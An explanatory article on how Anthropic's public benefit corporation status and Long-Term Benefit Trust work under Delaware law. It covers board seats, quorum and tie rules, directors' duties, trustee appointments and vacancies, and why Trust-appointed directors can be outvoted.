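# Public benefit corporations and long-term benefit trusts in AI lab governance: how trust-appointed directors can be outvoted

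## Background: who elects a company's board and how the board decides

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops the Claude family of artificial intelligence (AI) models. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long term. Unusually for a PBC, Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust has the right to elect four of the board's seven directors.

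The Trust is meant to restrain the company when commercial advantage conflicts with the public interest. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it gave the example of a future AI model that might pose catastrophic risks. It said the Trust could ensure that the company's leaders have an incentive to evaluate such a model carefully and do not put being first to market above every other goal. The Trust's main way to do this is to choose directors, who then vote on board decisions. How much influence this gives the Trust depends on some fairly ordinary company law.

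### What shareholders, directors and executives decide

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs its internal affairs. Shareholders in a Delaware company elect the directors and can remove them. They also vote on a few fundamental changes, including mergers, the sale of substantially all the company's assets, and dissolution. *§ 141. Board of directors*, part of Delaware's General Corporation Law, makes the board rather than the shareholders responsible for running the business, either by managing it directly or by directing those who do.

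In practice, the board delegates most of the work to executives. It selects and oversees the leadership team, especially the chief executive, and the executives hire and manage everyone else. Executives therefore make most company decisions without a board vote, under authority the board has already given them.

Each group controls the next mainly by appointing and dismissing people. A shareholder who objects to a product launch cannot order the executives to stop it, and can only try to elect directors who will. The trustees are in much the same position, because being a trustee does not give someone a seat or a vote on Anthropic's board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that, under the powers described in Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It can elect and remove certain directors, and those directors would have to win a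 board vote on the dismissal.

Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, and that directors often receive part of their pay in shares. These arrangements push a board towards stockholders' financial interests, even where the law allows it to weigh other interests. Anthropic therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", one with the power to choose directors and no financial reason to favour profit.

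### How a charter divides a board among share classes

A company's founders create it by filing a charter, also called a certificate of incorporation, with the State of Delaware. The Delaware Code requires the charter to state, among other things, the company's purposes and the stock it may issue. Bylaws set out more detailed internal rules and cannot contradict the charter.

The simplest company has one class of stock with one vote per share, and anyone who holds more than half the shares can normally elect the whole board. A company's charter can instead create several classes with different rights. Founders and employees typically hold common stock. Investors in a private company usually hold preferred stock, which carries some priority over common stock, for example when the company is sold.

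Classes of stock can differ in voting rights as well as financial rights, and a class can have one without the other. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes an example of each. Class N stock, held mainly by strategic business partners, has the same economic rights as the Class A stock on sale to the public but no vote on general matters. Class T stock, which the Trust holds, has no economic rights. It lets the Trust elect certain directors but gives it no other vote on matters put to stockholders generally. Class T stock did have a financial claim when the Trust began, but Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside counsel who helped design the Trust, described that claim as very small in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

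Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code permits a charter to give the holders of any class of shares the right to elect one or more directors. The class can be any size, so a single share with no monetary value can elect four directors if the charter says so.

When a class of shareholders elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause, meaning without showing misconduct or some other serious ground. Anthropic's other shareholders therefore cannot vote out a Trust-appointed director merely because they dislike the director's decisions, and the Trust cannot vote out a director whom another class elected.

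How much control a class's seats give it also depends on the size of the board. Four seats are a majority on a seven-member board but only half of an eight-member one. Under section 141(b), the bylaws set the number of directors or the method for setting it, unless the charter sets the number. In that case, only a charter amendment can change it.

### Delaware's default voting rules

Delaware law sets voting rules for boards that have not adopted their own. Under these rules, each director has one vote, though section 141 only implies this, in a passage on what follows when a charter gives a director more or less than one.

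A board can vote only if a quorum of directors is present. By default, a quorum is a majority of the total number of directors. The charter or bylaws can set a higher number. Unless the charter forbids it, the bylaws can also set a lower one, down to a third of the total. Directors who join by telephone or video count as present.

The "total number" is the number of authorised seats, including vacant ones. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, applied this rule in *Applied Energetics v. Farley*. Farley, the only remaining director on a three-seat board, issued himself 25 million shares and granted himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The company's bylaws followed the statutory default, so a quorum was two, and the court held that he could not validly take either action alone. On a seven-seat board the default quorum is four, and it remains four after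 a resignation.

Once a quorum is present, a majority of the directors present can act for the board, unless the charter or bylaws require a larger vote. On a seven-seat board, a motion needs four votes if six or seven directors attend. If only four or five attend, three votes are enough, so a minority of the full board can bind the company.

A motion needs votes from a majority of the directors present, including any who abstain. Suppose six directors attend, and three vote for a motion, two vote against it and one abstains. The motion fails because three is not a majority of six. If the abstaining director had not attended, it would have passed, because three is a majority of five.

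A majority cannot avoid these requirements by signing a written consent, because Section 141(f) allows a board to act without a meeting only if every director consents. The board can, however, delegate many decisions to a committee of one or more directors. A committee's default quorum is a majority of the directors then serving on it, so vacant committee seats are left out of the total, unlike vacant board seats.

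#### Why a tied motion fails

A motion needs more than half the votes to pass, so it fails if six directors attend and split three to three. Section 141 does not give the chair a casting vote or provide any other default way to break the tie, so matters stay as they were before the meeting.

A tied vote defeats a motion, so it favours the directors who want no change. A merger needs the board's approval, so three of six directors can block one by voting against it. But if the executives already have authority to release a product and three directors vote to delay it, a tie defeats the delay and the release goes ahead. A motion to dismiss the chief executive also fails on a tie, since an officer ordinarily stays in post until they resign, the board removes them, or a successor takes over. Directors who want to restrain executives can therefore block a proposal that needs board approval with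 half the votes, but they need a majority to halt something already under way.

#### Directors with more than one vote

Directors have one vote each by default, but Section 141(d) allows a charter to give any of them more or less voting power, regardless of which shareholders elected them. A majority then means a majority of the directors' votes. If one of six directors has two votes, that director and two allies can defeat the other three by four votes to three. Anthropic's charter before its stock market listing contained a narrower provision of this kind, the deadlock vote, which gave the chief executive, if a director, an additional vote when the board was tied.

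### Anthropic's seven seats before the listing

The table below shows the board in early October 2026. It follows *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a pseudonymous writer who worked from Anthropic's charter as amended that September.

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Serving directors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
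| Holders of voting preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust, through Class T stock | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan; one seat vacant |

The entry for Liddell is an inference. Anthropic did not say who had elected him when it announced his appointment, and loops assigned him to the Trust by elimination. The preferred shareholders' representative is the Electing Preferred Director. Anthropic created that seat when it set up the Trust in its present form, so that the board would hear directly from its Series C and later investors.

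The table describes the company before its listing. Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, Fox Business, 2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the Trust's share of the board after the listing at four of seven directors, still the same as before. But under the listing plan, shareholders now choose the other directors in a general vote, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of that vote through a single Class F share.

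Both before and after the listing, the Trust has had the right to fill most of the board's seats. In its registration statement, Anthropic says that Trust-appointed directors are to form a majority of the board's "authorized members". An authorised seat is a place on the board, whether or not anyone fills it, and only serving directors can vote. In October 2026 the Trust had four seats but only three serving directors, the same number that other shareholders had elected.

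The Trust can have the right to elect a majority of the board and still lack a majority of votes. A vacancy is the most visible cause, but even when all four of its seats are filled, its directors can fall short if one of them misses a meeting or disagrees with the rest. The Trust can remove a director whose judgement it no longer trusts, but it cannot vote in that director's place.

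## What public benefit status requires of directors, and who can enforce it

Anthropic's directors all owe the same legal duties, whichever shareholders elected them. The duties specific to PBCs come from sections 361 to 368 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which the state added in 2013. The Delaware Code's current *Public Benefit Corporations* text leaves ordinary corporate law in force except where these sections add to or differ from it. Quorums, majorities and ties therefore work in a PBC as they do in any other Delaware corporation.

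### The benefit named in the charter

Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. The benefit must be a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The statute provides a non-exhaustive list of such effects, including artistic, medical, scientific and technological ones.

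Anthropic changed the wording of its charter's purpose after 2021. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared copies of the company's charters that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the State of Delaware. In the 2021 version, Anthropic was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In every later version up to 2024, its purpose was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity".

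CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, a Reuters explainer, quotes the same words from the charter of 7 May 2026. Reuters Breakingviews' *Η Anthropic μπορεί να βοηθήσει καλύτερα την ανθρωπότητα* (2026), a column published after Anthropic's public filing, also gives the purpose, in Greek translation.

The newer wording drops the three kinds of improvement and adds a time horizon, which makes giving up revenue now a little easier to defend. But developing advanced AI is part of the stated benefit, so a director can cite that benefit as readily for releasing a model as for holding it back. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technical development and commercialization.

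### The duty to balance

Section 365(a) requires the board to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit, but doesn't say how to weigh or rank them. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) contrasts this with an ordinary Delaware company, whose directors may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially.

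A charter can go further and rank the interests. CNA reports that OpenAI's October 2025 charter requires its board to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. Anthropic's stated benefit contains no such priority, but the company warned investors in its listing documents that the board may not resolve conflicts in their favour.

Anthropic also told investors that it could not assure them it would achieve its "Company Purpose", a phrase that appears 42 times in the prospectus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The statute does not require success, so a PBC can fail to produce its public benefit without any director breaking the law.

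### How the law protects directors

Directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders. Under Section 365(b), the public benefit does not extend these duties to anyone else. Someone harmed by a Claude model therefore cannot sue Anthropic's directors for balancing the three interests badly, even if protecting people like them was part of the benefit.

The same section also gives directors a safe harbour against stockholder claims. When a decision involves the balancing requirement, the law treats a director as having met their fiduciary duties if the decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Broadly, a director is disinterested if they have no personal stake in the outcome beyond any they share with other stockholders.

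Owning stock in the PBC does not by itself create a conflict of interest, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. A founder with a large holding in Anthropic can therefore vote on a model release and normally still count as disinterested.

Directors also face little risk of paying damages. Delaware law lets a company's charter exempt them from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under Section 365(c), a director's failure to balance the required interests counts as neither bad faith nor disloyalty for this exemption, as long as the director has no conflict of interest and the charter does not say otherwise.

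### What the company must report

A PBC must report to its stockholders at least once every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Under section 366, the report must include:

- the objectives the board has set;
- the standards it uses to measure progress;
- factual information based on those standards;
- an assessment of how well the company has done.

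The board chooses both the objectives and the standards. The law does not require an independent audit, and the report need only go to stockholders. A charter or bylaws can require publication, more frequent reports or outside certification.

Experts told the Associated Press that the arrangements in Anthropic's filing leave it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Boston 25 News). Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, expected the stock market listing to bring out much more information, because investors would ask questions and the company would want their trust. That information would help outsiders judge Anthropic's conduct but would not give them new power to change it.

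### Who can sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires the plaintiffs to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% or shares worth $2 million at market value, whichever is less.

For a private company worth $1 trillion, a 2% stake is worth $20 billion, assuming every share is worth the same. Few investors could own that much of one company. If the company lists its shares, a $2 million stake is enough, which is 0.0002% of its value.

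Anthropic moved from the first rule to the second when it listed its shares. At the offer price of $83 a share, The Tech Portal valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, based on shares outstanding. Two per cent of that is about $22 billion, or some 265 million shares. At the same price, 24,097 shares, worth just over $2 million, meet the threshold for a listed company.

Plaintiffs must still satisfy the ordinary rules for derivative actions, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. One of these, section 327, generally requires the plaintiff to have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. An activist who bought $2 million of Anthropic stock after a reckless release could not normally bring a derivative suit over that release.

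On a plain reading of section 367, the Trust could not bring a balancing suit alone. After the listing, it holds one Class T share, which it cannot sell. That share is far below the 2% ownership threshold and has no market value to count towards the $2 million alternative. The Trust could perhaps join shareholders who meet the threshold, but otherwise it must rely on its right to elect and remove directors.

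The right to sue therefore belongs to shareholders. Some of them may care a great deal about AI safety, but shareholders more often sue because a decision has cost them money. That was the complaint in the first case to test the duties of PBC directors.

### The first court decision

The Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* on 29 July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students in the United States. According to Gibson Dunn's account, MPower was short of cash in early 2025, and its loan terms required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of January.

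Two funds that were already lenders to MPower and shareholders in it offered the company $20 million in new financing. In return, they wanted an option to convert about $109 million of debt into stock. The parties eventually set the conversion price at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's 2021 financing round. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to about 85%.

A committee of three independent directors looked for better offers and then approved the deal. Holders of more than half the stock had objected and demanded a shareholder vote. The chief executive and the company's lawyers had also recommended a vote, but the company never held one. Holders of roughly 30% of the stock sued the committee's members for breach of fiduciary duty. They also sued the funds for helping the members commit that breach.

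Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the case. Under Delaware law, directors who sell control of an ordinary company are expected to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders, a principle known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook held that this cannot be the only aim of PBC directors, because section 365(a) requires them to balance it against other interests.

Cook then applied the safe harbour. The plaintiffs had to allege facts suggesting that the committee had failed one of the safe harbour's conditions, and they had conceded that its members were disinterested. They argued that the committee was poorly informed, but only about its search for better offers, and alleged nothing about what it knew of the public benefit or the people affected. Cook read the condition about sound judgement as excluding only waste, an extreme standard met only when the company receives nothing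 in return, and MPower had received money it urgently needed.

Lawyers have mostly read the decision as favorable to directors. Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues concluded in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that PBC boards should have "significant protection and flexibility" if they are well informed, have no conflicts of interest and act with a rational purpose. Amy Simmerman is one of the lawyers who helped Anthropic design the Trust. Wachtell Lipton (2026) also found the protections substantial, but advised directors to document clearly that they had considered each interest.

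The decision leaves much open. Cook ruled on the complaint alone, before any trial, and the plaintiffs had made large concessions. They waited until late in the case to argue that the committee had done no balancing, and they gave no specific facts to support the claim. Cook did not decide whether courts should examine the sale of a PBC more strictly by asking if the board's balancing was reasonable. A higher court could also disagree with him.

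He suggested that, under this stricter review, plaintiffs would need to show that directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests. If later courts take that literally, a board that studied the finances carefully and ignored safety might still win. *Drakes Landing* did not test this, because its plaintiffs wanted a better deal for stockholders. Cook did not have to address the reverse case, in which a shareholder accuses a board of sacrificing the public benefit for profit.

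### Delaying or releasing a profitable model

Anthropic postponed releasing its Mythos model earlier in 2026 because it feared people could use it for cyberattacks, according to Reuters Breakingviews. Dario Amodei later listed the delay among the steps Anthropic had taken for safety and related policy goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi agreed that these steps had come at substantial cost to the company.

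Suppose a similar choice came before Anthropic's board. A new model is ready for sale, and the executives expect it to earn several billion dollars over the next six months. In tests, it finds and exploits software flaws much better than earlier models did, and the safety team wants to delay the release for those six months to build safeguards.

The board could lawfully vote for the delay. The directors would need to study the test results, the revenue at stake, and the risks to people whose systems an attacker might target. They could then decide that preventing a serious attack matters more than six months of sales. Under the safe harbour, they do not have to show that they chose the most profitable option, or even the best one, though a shareholder might think the delay far too cautious.

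On the same evidence, the board could lawfully vote for release. The directors might judge that existing safeguards are adequate and that defenders will use the model to find and repair flaws. They might also think that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. Each reason concerns the public benefit as well as profit, and the safe harbour protects the decision under the same conditions.

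Either decision could lose that protection because of how the directors made it. A board that released the model without looking at the test results would not be informed. A director with a large personal investment in a rival company might not be disinterested in a vote to delay. A board that considered only revenue would breach section 365(a), but a shareholder would have to find evidence of this, and most boards would have minutes that mention safety.

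Directors of an ordinary company could often choose the delay too. They would argue that it protected shareholders from lawsuits and reputational damage, and Delaware courts rarely second-guess such business judgements. PBC status matters most when the safer choice would cost shareholders money even in the long run.

### Whether the duty constrains directors

Morley and colleagues wrote that the PBC form "allows" Anthropic's board to pursue the public benefit alongside profit. On this view, the status mainly frees directors from pressure to maximise returns. Gadinis gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in Boston 25 News. He said Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform, but Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duties. Directors of a PBC could have weighed those doubts. In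 *Drakes Landing*, Cook rejected the idea that PBC directors must aim only for the best price, which supports this reading.

However, the statute requires the board to balance the interests, using the word "shall", so directors cannot lawfully decide to disregard the public benefit altogether. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on Anthropic's October filing, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions if someone with no commitment to the company's mission acquired the Trust's Class T stock.

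The duty is unlikely to force a determined board to give up much profit. The board chooses its own measures of success, only shareholders can sue, and a court is likely to accept an informed and disinterested decision unless it is close to absurd. Directors must still find out how a decision affects the public and consider that alongside profit.

This helps a Trust-appointed director who wants to delay a model only if enough other directors agree. If the motion passes, the law protects the directors who supported it against shareholders who wanted the revenue. If it fails, the director cannot overturn the result in court merely because colleagues weighed the competing interests differently. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test would come if the public benefit became costly. The statute largely leaves the decision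 in that situation to a majority of the directors.

### Giving up the status

A PBC can become an ordinary company by amending its charter to remove the public benefit provisions. Delaware's Section 363 used to require a supermajority of stockholders to approve this change, but the state repealed that requirement in 2020, as Gibson Dunn notes. The section now covers only mergers involving certain nonprofit corporations.

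The ordinary rule for charter amendments, in section 242, applies instead. The board must adopt a resolution proposing the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding stock entitled to vote must then approve it. An amendment that would harm the rights of a class may also need that class's approval. A charter can require a larger vote.

The board must propose the change first, so a majority of directors who want Anthropic to remain a PBC can block it. If the board did propose it, the founders' Class F share would be enough to approve it under the statutory rule. This assumes that the amendment counts as a general matter and that neither the charter nor a class vote imposes a further requirement.

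xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, has already given up a similar status. Musk founded the company in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reports that its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". Its reporting duties were stricter than Delaware's because Nevada law required an outsider to assess its compliance every year and the company to publish a report.

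xAI ended the status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI. The public learned of it the following year, when CNBC reported on records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Nevada law governed the change, so it is no guide to the vote Anthropic would need. Anthropic would also find it much harder to make such a change unnoticed. xAI was a private company at the time, whereas a listed company has to describe a proposed charter amendment publicly before its shareholders vote on it.

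## How the Trust gets its seats and who chooses the trustees

PBC status lets Anthropic's directors weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public for how they do it. To address this, the company's founders planned a Long-Term Benefit Committee. Investment documents from 2021 provided for the committee, which was to elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic spent the time until then reworking the design and asking outside lawyers and scholars to look for weaknesses in it, and the committee became the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

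### A trust without beneficiaries

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a kind that Delaware law allows to serve an aim rather than particular people. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for people such as a couple's children, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's main property is its Class T stock, and its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that the company balances the three interests a PBC has to consider.

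The trustees' duty is therefore close to the directors' own. It includes shareholders' financial interests, so trustees may not choose directors who would ignore profit altogether.

Because the Trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, someone else has to be able to enforce it. Morley and colleagues wrote that the Trust Agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a minimum share of its equity for a minimum period, but they did not give either figure. They mentioned no right for the public to enforce the Trust, although much of its purpose is to protect the public. Enforcement normally means asking a court to hold trustees to the terms of a trust, so a shareholder who merely disliked the trustees' choice of director would have a weak case. The right to enforce the Trust is separate from shareholders' power to change it.

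The Trust has places for five Voting Trustees, usually just called trustees. It also has an Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution with narrow powers, whose job is to keep the Trust subject to Delaware law and the jurisdiction of Delaware courts.

### What Class T stock carries

The Trust elects directors through its Class T stock. It held 1,000 shares of that stock until September 2026. A charter amendment that month combined them into one, according to loops. This did not affect the Trust's power, because it still holds the whole class.

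The stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions. Under the September 2026 charter, these include transferring a sufficiently capable AI model or a majority of the company's shares. The charter in force in 2024 gave the Trust five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock carrying half or more of the total voting power.

Trustees who object to a transaction can urge the directors they elected to oppose it, or replace those directors with people who will, but the notice does not give them a veto. Five days is very little time to find a new director of a major company, so the notice is most useful if the Trust's existing directors are already willing to act.

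Class T stock has no expiry date. Under the September charter, it can become ordinary common stock only with the consent of the Trust and the approval of large majorities of other shareholders. Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed an earlier version of the charter in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) and also concluded that the stock would last until the Trust chose to convert it, though he admitted that this reading "seems crazy". However, the Trust Agreement is a separate contract and may give shareholders another route.

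### Why the Trust has votes but no financial stake

Anthropic based its case for the Trust on externalities, which are costs or benefits, such as pollution, that a transaction creates for people who did not agree to it. Customers, employees and suppliers deal directly with a company and can demand a better price or safer terms, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve outsiders less well as the effects on them grow.

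Anthropic thought AI might produce larger externalities than any earlier technology. It had in mind harms ranging from economic disruption to threats to humanity as a whole, and benefits such as great improvements in health. It also thought AI was moving too fast for laws and social norms to keep up. It therefore wanted some directors to answer to people other than investors.

Trustees who owned a lot of Anthropic stock would have much the same incentives as its other investors. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50, up from an offer price of $83, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026). A trustee with 10,000 shares would have gained $285,000 on paper at the opening price, and would have had a strong personal reason to oppose anything that might delay the listing.

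Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether a future model needs security strong enough to withstand an attack by a nation state. It did not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought profit and the public benefit rarely conflicted.

Trustees with no stake have one less reason to favour profit, but that does little to help them against people who have a great deal of money at risk. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Stein-Perlman argued that acting against "massively incentivized stakeholders" is inherently hard, and that the Trust Agreement could easily leave the trustees too weak to do it, even if its drafters meant well.

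Trustees also depend on the company for much of what they know. Morley and colleagues described the trustees as having a broad right to request information and resources that are reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse some requests, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

### From one seat in five to four in seven

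In 2023, Anthropic's board had five seats, and the Trust could elect one director. The number it could elect was to rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones.

The charter that Stein-Perlman obtained in 2024 set the date for the last step. The Trust would reach its full entitlement on the earlier of:

- the close of business on 24 May 2027;
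- eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total.

The eight months ran from the board's determination, not from the day the money arrived. If the board had made that determination on 1 March 2025, the final step would have come on 1 November 2025. Without a determination, the Trust would have had to wait until May 2027, however much the company had raised. Anthropic's registration statement gives a total of $141.1 billion raised by 30 June 2026, far above the $6 billion mark (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

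The fundraising trigger therefore gave the existing directors some influence over when the Trust could elect a majority, but they could not delay the change past the fixed date of May 2027 without amending the charter.

Anthropic took the gradual approach because it regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes. It also believed that a young company often works best with simple governance, and that outside checks matter more as the company's effects on society grow.

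#### When three seats became four

Anthropic's board had five directors at the start of 2026, so three seats made a majority. Anthropic (2026) announced on 13 February that Chris Liddell had joined as the sixth director, which meant the Trust needed a fourth seat for a majority. Vas Narasimhan became the seventh director on 14 April. Anthropic said that with his arrival, Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board", which means they hold at least four of the seven seats.

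It did not name the four. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, could identify only Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Narasimhan from the company's announcements. He first thought the fourth was Liddell, then decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei, its president. Loops's later reading of the September 2026 charter suggests the fourth was Liddell.

The Trust had filled four of the seven board seats by 14 April 2026, and the September charter gives it the right to fill four. Its entitlement probably changed when the company enlarged the board in early 2026, although the appointments alone do not establish the date of the charter amendment.

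Some later descriptions are out of date on this point. In October 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) still described a right to elect a growing share of the board and "eventually a majority". Kingston had noticed the same future tense on the page about the Trust that Anthropic continued to link to.

The larger board kept the Trust's margin at one seat. On the five-member board, the Trust's three seats would have left one for the Series C and later investors and one for everyone else. The larger board had room for a second director elected by common shareholders, so both Dario and Daniela Amodei could keep seats that did not depend on the Trust.

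### How trustees choose their successors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have chosen new ones. Morley and colleagues compared this to how a nonprofit hospital's directors fill seats on their own board.

Trustees serve one-year terms, so any who want to stay need their colleagues' support every year. The group can therefore decline to reappoint an ineffective member without proving misconduct. Needing that support could also discourage a trustee from opposing the others, particularly when the group is small.

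Before appointing someone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Anthropic and its lawyers don't mention a company veto in their accounts. Still, candidates will know that the chief executive, whom they may have to restrain, had a say in their appointment.

When Ben Bernanke joined the Trust in July 2026, Anthropic said it compensates trustees only for their time and service. Their fees do not rise with the share price, but trustees would still lose that money if they left.

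There may be other rules. When loops wrote in early October 2026, neither the Trust Agreement nor the Voting Agreement was public. The charter implies that the Trust is a party to the Voting Agreement. Loops thought this contract might require the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways, which would give the trustees less freedom in filling their four seats than the charter suggests.

### Trustees and vacancies since 2023

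The table shows each change in the Trust's membership from its public announcement to October 2026. It assumes five places throughout.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards | Vacancies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first trustees | Neil Buddy Shah (chair), Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson | 0 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | Shah, Bahl, Christiano, Robinson | 1 |
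| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | Shah, Bahl, Robinson | 2 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | Shah, Bahl, Robinson, Fontaine | 1 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Anthropic announces that Bahl and Robinson have finished their terms | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar | 2 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar, Bernanke | 1 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves to become an Anthropic executive | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke | 2 |
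| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs | 1 |

The Trust has not had five trustees since December 2023. Kingston, writing when it had three, wondered whether investors had voted to make it smaller. That seems not to have happened, because Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes the revised prospectus of November 2026, reports that the Trust is still meant to have five.

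Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the only founding trustee left and therefore the only current trustee whom Anthropic's board selected. Earlier trustees chose the other three in consultation with the company.

#### Cuéllar's move to the company

Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined the Trust on 21 January 2026. At the time, Anthropic (2026) expected him to leave the presidency of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July and return to Stanford University. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, Kahn reported.

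Cuéllar could hardly have remained an independent trustee while reporting to Anthropic's leadership as an executive. Leaving the Trust resolved that conflict from then on, but a trustee can have a conflict before leaving. A trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic, or is already discussing a job there, has a financial reason to stay on good terms with its executives, even without owning stock.

There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor Morley and colleagues mentioned a waiting period before a trustee can join the company. A waiting period would address the problem more directly than the ban on owning equity, which covers only one way Anthropic could reward a trustee.

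### What vacancies do to the Trust's ability to act

The Trust's Class T stock carries the same right to elect directors to Anthropic's board whether the Trust has five trustees or three, so a vacancy among the trustees does not reduce the Trust's voting power.

Past appointments suggest that three trustees are enough to elect a director. The Trust had three members when Kreps joined the board in May 2024, when Hastings joined in May 2025 and when Narasimhan joined in April 2026. It also had three when Liddell joined.

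The published accounts do not give the trustees' quorum or voting rules, so it is unclear how many of the three had to agree. If a decision requires a majority of all five trustee positions, all three had to agree. If it requires a majority of those serving, two were enough to choose a director. The four trustees in office after Stubbs's appointment could also split evenly, and the accounts do not describe a way to break a tie.

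Vacancies also leave fewer trustees to do the work. They have to find directors, choose new trustees and advise Anthropic's leadership, and most have demanding jobs elsewhere. When Stubbs joined in October, one of the Trust's board seats had been empty since May 2026. The shortage of trustees may have contributed to the delay, which the company has not explained.

### Whether the trustees know enough about AI safety

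Critics regarded the first two trustees to leave, Christiano and Matheny, as the Trust's AI safety experts. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Matheny led RAND, a research institute that works on security and public policy. Kingston quotes Stein-Perlman as calling it potentially "quite concerning" that the Trust had not replaced them with other safety experts and was also choosing directors from outside the field.

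Kingston made a more specific criticism in 2026, when the trustees were Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke. He thought they could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption well, but he was less confident about alignment and loss of control, the danger that people may be unable to correct or stop a powerful AI system. He did note that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction.

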